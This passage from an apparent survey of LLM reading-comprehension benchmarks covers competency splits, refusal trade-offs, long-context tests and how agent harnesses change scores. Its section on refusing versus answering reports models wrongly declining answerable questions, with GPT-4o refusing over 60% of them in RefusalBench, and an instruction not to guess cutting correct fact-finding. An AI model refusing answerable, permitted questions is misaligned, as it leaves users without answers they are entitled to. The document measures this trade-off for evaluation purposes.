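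Different models led on different skills, which suggests that the skills are at least partly separate. Llama-3.1-70B did best on all three inferring datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both organising datasets, and GPT-4o on both selecting datasets. On the HotpotQA items, Llama led GPT-4o by 17 points.

Xiao and colleagues also calculate correlations between the datasets, and take the pattern to confirm that the five skills fit together as theories of reading predict. Four models are far too few to show this. They can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated tests will give the same ranking about once in 24 times. Twelve datasets make 66 pairs, so about three pairs would give identical rankings by chance.

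Comparing the supporting sentences with the answers is more useful. Models gave a correct answer with the wrong supporting sentence on 2.3% to 4.8% of locating questions, and a correct answer with the wrong set of sentences on 12.8% to 22.5% of inferring questions. Answer scores may therefore blur the difference between competencies, because a model can sometimes get an integration question right without finding all the sentences it is supposed to combine.

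### What reading tests for people measure

Tests of human reading also divide comprehension into parts. In 2018, PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, had three subscales for reading processes: "locating information", "understanding" and "evaluating and reflecting" (OECD, 2020). It had two more subscales, one for reading from a single source and one for reading from multiple sources. PIRLS, which tests younger children, has four processes: retrieving stated information, making straightforward inferences, interpreting and integrating ideas, and evaluating content (IEA, *Dimensionality of PIRLS 2021*, 2025).

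PIRLS reports results for the four processes on two scales. According to PIRLS's *Results for Comprehension Processes*, the first scale covers retrieval and straightforward inference, which often involve a small part of the text, and accounts for half of the items. The second covers interpreting, integrating and evaluating, which often involve larger parts or the whole text. PIRLS therefore groups simple inference with identification, and integration with harder kinds of interpretation. This division is close to what Goldman and colleagues call scope.

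Pupils who do well on one part of these tests tend to do well on the others. In PISA, scores on the reading subscales depend more on a general factor shared across the whole test than on a factor specific to reading. This pattern resembles the high correlations in SciCUEval and is based on far more test-takers.

Subscales can still be useful when they correlate strongly, because they can show relative strengths and weaknesses. In 2018, pupils in England were relatively strong at locating information and at evaluating and reflecting, but weaker at understanding, according to the National Literacy Trust's *PISA 2018 England report release* (2019). A teacher could act on that, and a developer could similarly act on learning that a model finds facts well but combines them badly.

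An earlier framework for the PIRLS reading test also warns that retrieving a stated fact is not always easier than interpreting a whole text, because texts differ in length, sentence structure, abstractness and organisation. Similarly, finding a fact in a table of 300 compounds may be no easier than drawing an inference from a short research text.

### The trade-off between refusing and answering

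SciCUEval counts refusals only on unanswerable questions, so a model can raise its absence-detection score by refusing more often. A fairer measure gives equal weight to answerable and unanswerable questions:

balanced accuracy = (R + A) / 2,

where R is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses and A is the share of answerable questions that it does not refuse. A model that always refuses gets 50%, and so does one that never does.

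SciCUEval doesn't report A, the share of answerable questions that a model doesn't refuse, but A must be at least as high as the identification score because a correct answer is not a refusal. Comparing identification with absence detection is reasonable because the absence-detection questions are identification questions without the relevant entry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B therefore have a balanced accuracy of at least 66%. GPT-4o falls between 55% and 60%, and DeepSeek-V3 between 48% and 53%, so V3 barely distinguishes the two kinds of question, if at all. ChemDFM refused about as many unanswerable questions as GPT-4o, but it may also have refused many answerable ones, so its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 32% to 60%.

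A model's position on this trade-off can differ greatly between tests. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) starts with 200 answerable questions and alters the question or the text, for example by removing a crucial fact or adding a contradiction. The model should still answer if the change is mild. If the change makes an answer impossible, the model should refuse and choose the right reason from a list.

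On the short-answer half of this benchmark, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered, so its balanced accuracy was below 68%. In SciCUEval, by contrast, it answered 80% of the questions it should have refused. The two benchmarks use different texts and different instructions, and a list of reasons for refusing may well encourage a model to refuse. An absence-detection score can therefore depend on the wording of the test as well as on the model, which could be one reason it correlates weakly with other scores.

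Across the models in RefusalBench, the rates of wrongly refusing and wrongly answering had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other. The results also suggest that refusing well is a separate skill from answering well. In the Qwen 1.5 family, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between the models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, but refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. In the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model's refusal accuracy was about three times the smaller one's, while its answer accuracy was slightly lower. Comparisons within a family are better evidence of separate abilities than a correlation across unrelated models, because models in one family share much of their design and training.

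Refusal accuracy counts only refusals with the correct reason, so it understates how often a model notices that something is wrong. It was also much lower on questions about several documents, where the best score was 47.4%, compared with 73.0% on short-answer questions. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point.

### Telling a model not to guess

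Many developers instruct models to say that they don't know if the answer is not in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured the drawbacks of this instruction. They planted invented facts in Balzac's novels and tested four models from 2025 with and without it. They scored the models separately on finding facts, drawing inferences and avoiding invented answers.

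| Model and condition | Finding facts | Inference | No invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, all lengths, no instruction | 96.4% | 95.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all lengths, with instruction | 90.3% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, full window, no instruction | 89.0% | 88.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, full window, with instruction | 72.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all lengths, no instruction | 99.4% | 93.6% | 86.7% |
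| DeepSeek-V3.2, all lengths, with instruction | 98.7% | 94.0% | 91.2% |

For GPT-5 mini at its full window of 272,000 tokens, the instruction raised the score for avoiding invented answers and lowered the score for finding facts by the same number of points. The average of the two scores was 81% with or without the instruction, so it made the model more cautious but no better at telling which answers were in the text. Averaged over all lengths, the gain in avoiding invented answers was larger than the loss in finding facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained four and a half points on avoiding invented answers and lost less than one on finding facts, while the instruction made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5.

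The results without the instruction also show that a model can be better at finding facts than at drawing inferences. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 78.7% of the facts but got 58.5% of the inferences right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 98% on both.

### When missing information justifies a "no"

Sometimes a model should answer a question even when the text leaves out the information it asks about. Suppose the footbridge file included a list of closures that didn't mention the Mill Lane footbridge, and someone asked whether that bridge had ever closed. The right answer is no if the list is a complete record of closures, but if the list is only an extract, the model should reply that the file doesn't contain enough information to tell.

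*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction with 2,500 pairs of items. The two items in a pair have the same question and list the same facts, but only one item's list covers everything the question asks about. The table shows how often three models made each kind of error, first with a plain question and then with the rule spelled out and an instruction to reason step by step.

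| Model | Unjustified "no", plain | Unjustified "no", with rule and reasoning | Unnecessary "unknown", plain | Unnecessary "unknown", with rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 27.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 24.8% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Some of Min and colleagues' prompts support their conclusion that prompting shifts errors from one kind to the other without consistently removing them. When they told Qwen3.5-9B to check its own answer, unjustified "no" answers fell to 8.8%, but unnecessary "unknown" answers rose to 42.3%. However, the rule with step-by-step reasoning reduced both kinds of error for two models and raised balanced accuracy for all three, by between 13 and 24 points.

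The models still did poorly when only the type of source implied that a list was partial. They correctly answered "unknown" in at most 28% of these cases in the main comparison, and Gemma did so in at most 7%. The models usually recognised complete lists, so their main error was treating partial lists as complete. Recognising what a source covers requires inference, so even absence detection is not entirely separate from the other competencies.

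### Noticing deleted text

A related test measures whether a model can identify what is missing from a text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and the prompts averaged only 5,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1, at 71.2%, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%.

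Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, but averaged 39% when finding missing lines in the same two kinds of document. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism handles gaps poorly because a gap contains no tokens to attend to. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. This fits their explanation, but a placeholder also marks where the missing text was, which would make the task easier even if the explanation were wrong.

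AbsenceBench has a model compare an original text with a copy, line by line, to find the lines missing from the copy. This is closer to integration across the whole context, and quite different from testing whether a model admits that it lacks an answer, though both kinds of test can be described as being about "absence".

The difficulty of finding omissions matters when models check other models' work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines models that review clinical notes for errors. A judge can quote an invented statement or a wrong dose, but not something the note leaves out. A further check upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses that judges reported, compared with 6.1% of the suspected omissions. An automated search for better instructions produced a prompt that has the judge list individual items to check, so that finding a gap becomes a series of identification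 tasks.

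## How current models do on tests built for integration and inference

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to build benchmarks on which a model can't do well just by finding the right passage. Some require the model to use most of the text, and others require it to draw conclusions that no document states. Models have improved quickly on some of these benchmarks, but many recent scores come from models that can search files and run programs, and these tools can change which competencies a question tests.

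### Questions that need the whole text

*LongBench Pro* labels each item by how much of the text a reader needs. It has 1,500 items, five for each combination of 25 tasks, two languages (English and Chinese) and six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Fourteen tasks (840 items) are full-context, meaning the evidence lies in several distant parts of the text. The other eleven (660 items) are partial-context and depend mainly on one part. In one full-context item, the model gets the nine parts of an article in the wrong order and has to put them in order. In one partial-context item, it has to identify which source paragraphs support the second sentence of a summary.

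Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 46 models tested, at 73.4, ahead of GPT-5 at 72.6. The models scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on full-context tasks than on partial-context ones. Length mattered less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000.

The gap is probably not all due to integration, because the full-context and partial-context tasks also differ in their questions and scoring rules. When the task is to sort documents into groups, for example, the full-context version requires the percentage in each group and is scored by a form of exact match, while the partial-context version requires a list of examples and is scored by F1. Some full-context tasks also require little integration. A model has to read a whole text to list every misspelled word in it, but doesn't have to combine anything.

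Some of the labels may be wrong. One sample question labeled full-context asks what passengers on a coach say about a man named Torrington, but the evidence seems to be in a single conversation. Such errors may be rare, since in a check of 300 items, the language, length, task and context labels were all correct for 99.3%.

### Adding up many judgements or many figures

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests integration on a much larger scale. In its synthetic half, the context is a long list of short texts, each with a date and a user number. The model might have to say which label is most common, or whether a label became more common after a certain date. The labels are not in the context, so the model has to classify each text itself and then count. Each text is easy to classify, because the researchers chose simple tasks and removed examples that two weaker models both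 got wrong.

The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the cast plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, which fans of the show had already counted by hand. Each context contains one to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.7% on the synthetic half and 57.9% on the transcripts. The two halves are about equally difficult at the same length, but the synthetic half also includes much shorter contexts, which raise its overall score. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that models have trouble finding and adding up the information, not labelling it.

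Another cause of some low scores is missing answers. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing on the synthetic half, although it did fairly well on the transcripts. It gave no answer in 56.3% of the 2,400 synthetic runs that the researchers sampled. They suspect that it kept labelling texts until it ran out of room.

The scoring rule for counts also makes long contexts look harder. If the correct count is *y* and the model answers *ŷ*, then

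score = 0.75^|*y* − *ŷ*|.

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06. A count that is 1% too high is off by one when the correct answer is 100 and by ten when it is 1,000. Longer contexts tend to have larger counts, so a model's score could fall as the context grows even if its relative error stays the same.

In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) test models on calculations from figures stated in documents. They built tables of key values about companies, universities and real estate, taking some values from structured sources and using language models to extract the rest from documents such as company reports. They then queried the relevant table to get the correct answer to each question. The tested model gets only the question and the original documents. One hard question asks for the average graduation rate of universities that admit fewer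 than half of their applicants, and then for the universities in that group whose rate is more than 15 points above the average.

The benchmark has 1,316 questions, split equally among four collection sizes. GPT-5 did best at the smallest size, with 82.0%. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro used in three ways. In the third column, the model reads the collection piece by piece, keeps notes of a fixed length, and answers from the notes alone.

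| Size of collection in tokens | Full text in context | Notes taken while reading | Retrieval pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 | 80.2% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Up to 1 million | 50.7% | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| Up to 4 million | Too long | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| Up to 10 million | Too long | 11.1% | 1.2% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that retrieval collapses on such questions and that note-taking is more promising. Retrieval did badly at a million tokens. But in most tests at 4 million tokens and all tests at 10 million, the pipeline fetched fewer passages than there were documents, so it could not have returned a figure from each one. A pipeline that searched the documents one by one might do much better. Note-taking did worse than giving the model the full text at both sizes where the full text fitted in the context window.

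A human expert solved none of the 12 questions at 4 million tokens, so the researchers describe the larger collections as beyond human ability. But the expert had 90 minutes per question, enough to read perhaps 25,000 of the about 3 million words. Someone with more time and a spreadsheet could work through the same documents.

CorpusQA questions are integration questions in SciCUEval's sense. They can require dozens of figures and several steps of arithmetic, but a database query can answer each one once the figures are in a table.

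### Conclusions that no document states

AA-LCR is closer to a test of inference. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, designed it to resemble office work, such as comparing financial measures across company reports or tracking relationships through legal documents. It has 100 questions, 63 of them about companies, and 30 sets of documents averaging about 99,000 tokens per set. Artificial Analysis says that every question requires information from several documents and that the answer must be inferred because no document states it. As in CorpusQA, some of this inference may be arithmetic.

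Students wrote the questions and had to make them hard enough that three weaker models failed to answer them. Other people, using the same documents, typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt, and at least one person answered each question correctly.

OpenAI's o3 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR* in August 2025 with 69.3%. As of November 2026, Kimi K3 leads version 1.1 with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3%. Because the benchmark changed between these dates, the 19-point difference is only a rough measure of progress. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the order of the top models could easily be due to chance.

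The recruitment company Mercor runs its own tests on the same questions. Its *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)* reports a best model score of 82.8% on the 100 public questions, and its *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended* reports 74.4% on a version with 89 additional tasks. The new tasks may be harder, and models may have seen some of the public questions in training.

Scores on a related test of medical records depend heavily on what counts as a good answer. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy of 98.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.7% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The main score also requires an answer to be complete and to contain no claim that contradicts the records, and one of the leading scores on that measure is only 61.1%. Current models evidently get the main point of a patient's file right far more often than they report everything that matters.

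PRELUDE, in which a model judges whether an invented backstory fits a novel, requires a less mechanical kind of inference. In one backstory for the general Xiahou Yuan in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a hermit teaches him magic for marching faster. No single sentence rules this out, but the novel is largely realistic and never shows a general using magic. Other cases are simple because one detail contradicts the backstory. For example, one backstory has Eustace Scrubb born in London, but the Narnia books give his birthplace as Cambridge.

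Yu, Chung and colleagues report that 88% of the 795 cases need evidence from more than one part of the book. The same share remains after removing the 94 cases in which a single detail contradicts the backstory. If they calculated it that way, the 88% includes 434 backstories that are consistent with the novel. To accept one of these, a reader must be confident that nothing in the book conflicts with it, which is more like absence detection than combining clues. Only 267 cases, or 34%, contradict the novel's wider plot or style.

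The published PRELUDE scores are from 2025, and no model read a whole novel. The models had either no text or 40 passages chosen by a search program, about 20,000 tokens in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 (averaged over the two possible verdicts) of 65.1 from memory and 60.7 with the passages. People scored 81.7 on a subset of 100 cases. When given the passages, many models became too quick to find contradictions in minor details. The results are good evidence that memory and search are not enough for this task, but they don't show how well a current model would do with the full novel in a million-token window.

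### What the makers of leading models report

Developers often report results on long-context tests that are easy to grade at any length. One is GraphWalks, in which the context is a long list of links between points with meaningless names. In its Parents task, the model lists every point that links directly to a given one, which requires several separate identifications. In its breadth-first search (BFS) task, the model starts at one point and finds those a set number of links away. Each step depends on the one before, so this task tests integration with some reasoning depth.

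In June, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the website Agentpedia, the card reports that Mythos 5 had an F1 of 97.5 on the Parents task with up to a million tokens, but 79.4 on BFS at the same length. Both tasks use the same type of text, so this 18-point gap is good evidence that a leading model of 2026 can still be much better at finding links than at following them. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on BFS with up to 256,000 tokens, so its score fell by about 12 points at the longer length. The older Opus 4.8 fell further, from 85.9 to 68.1.

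Another common test is MRCR, which has the model pick out one of several similar pieces of writing, such as the second poem about a certain topic. This task tests identification with very strong distractors, plus a little counting. DeepSeek reports 83.5% for its V4-Pro-Max model at a million tokens, according to LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M*. Neither test requires a model to infer anything from ordinary prose, so high scores on both are weak evidence that it could judge a backstory in PRELUDE.

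### LongBench v2 in 2026

Bai and colleagues' official LongBench v2 leaderboard lists no models from 2026. Its best score is 63.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 53.7% for human experts who had 15 minutes per question. Newer results come from model makers and other researchers. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. The site LLM Stats lists a score of 63.2% that Alibaba reported for Qwen3.5-397B.

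Other scores measure a model together with a harness, the program that controls what the model sees at each step and which tools it can use. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses. One was Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for programmers. The other was SPELL, designed by O'Connor, in which the model writes small programs that select what it will see in its next step. In the experiment by Belcak and colleagues, GPT 5.6 Sol searched documents stored as files.

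| Model | Harness | LongBench v2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None reported | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | None reported | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | SPELL | 61.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Files and a command line | 72.6% |

GPT-5.4's scores with Codex CLI and SPELL differ by more than the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, although the two GPT-5.4 runs cost about the same. O'Connor notes that Codex CLI is a mature harness that probably suits GPT-5.4's training, while SPELL is new and unfamiliar. A table that listed only model names would make this difference between harnesses look like a difference in reading ability.

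Scores on LongBench v2 have risen more slowly than those on AA-LCR, and the best model in the table still gets 27% of the questions wrong. Faulty questions could explain part of this, but probably not most of it. Bai and colleagues found fault with only two of the 70 questions they checked, so it is unlikely that much more than 10% of the questions are faulty.

### What tools change

Suppose an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools, has to find out how far the Harrow Street footbridge went over budget. It can search the file for "Harrow Street", copy the two amounts and have a program subtract one from the other. A labeller would call this an integration question, but the agent has turned it into two lookups and a calculation. The question about the bridge that had to close is harder to break up this way. It doesn't mention wind, so the agent has to find the safety rule first,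 which shows that a wind speed is needed.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, designed four tasks to show how much the harness matters:

- **People.** The model has to find the five people out of 160 who meet every condition in a list. If one condition is that the person eats fruit, a fondness for watermelon counts but a watermelon-scented candle does not.
- **Memos.** Fifteen of 700 memos contradict what others imply. For example, one memo says that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101 and another that she teaches on Monday morning, so a memo that puts the algebra teacher on Friday afternoon must be wrong.
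- **Calculation.** The model has to follow an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records, where each result determines which record to look for next.
- **Programs.** The model has to find five pairs among 200 programs that do the same thing in different ways.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mini-swe-agent and OpenCode let the model work with files and a command line. ReAct gives it a tool that searches by meaning, and RLM lets it split the text and send the pieces to other copies of a model.

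| Task | Text in context | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | ReAct | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 42% | 56% | 32% | 44% |
| Memos | 44% | 100% | 10% | 6% | 92% |
| Calculation | 94% | 88% | 96% | 82% | 76% |
| Programs | 44% | 42% | 0% | 52% | 2% |
| Average | 60.0% | 68.0% | 40.5% | 43.0% | 53.5% |
| Average cost per item | $0.82 | $0.82 | $2.90 | $1.93 | $4.30 |

Mini-swe-agent has the best average entirely because of its results on the memos. With that harness, the model collected the facts in a table and wrote a short program that combined them and checked every claim. The model still had to understand each memo, but the program did the integration. With OpenCode, which offers similar tools, the same model often reread the memos or checked overlapping groups of them separately, and it found the exact set only 10% of the time. The benefit of tools evidently depends on how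 the model uses them.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% on the memos when it read the text directly, but it may have missed very few of the faulty ones. An answer counts only if it names all 15 faulty memos and no others. A model with an independent 95% chance of recognising each faulty memo would find all 15 in 46% of cases.

On the people task, every harness scored lower than direct reading, though the drop for OpenCode is too small to mean much. This may be because a simple program cannot determine whether, for example, a scented candle is evidence of a habit. The model still has to make each such judgement, and a search can miss evidence that is worded unexpectedly. Searching by meaning also did badly on the memos, because it returned memos on similar subjects but not the full chain of facts needed to expose a contradiction.

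The same harnesses had different effects on older benchmarks. On 50 synthetic questions from Oolong with contexts of about 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% when it read the text directly and 86% with mini-swe-agent, at less than a third of the cost. Bertsch and colleagues had anticipated this, pointing out that a system could label the texts one at a time and leave the counting to a program, which would make Oolong mostly a test of classifying short texts. They included the game transcripts partly because those are much harder to divide into independent pieces. On 50 LongBench v2 questions, direct reading scored 62% and the four harnesses scored between 60% and 68%. The largest gain was three questions, so it could easily be chance.

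Tools can also change how models compare. Qwen3.8-27B solved none of the LongHarness items by direct reading but averaged 38.5% with OpenCode, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 40.5% in the same harness. GLM-5.3 rose from 9.5% to 42.5% with mini-swe-agent, and on the people task it beat GPT-5.6 Sol in that harness by 66% to 42%. Direct-reading scores are therefore the relevant ones for someone who plans to paste documents into a chat window, and scores for the same model in the same harness are the relevant ones for someone building an agent.
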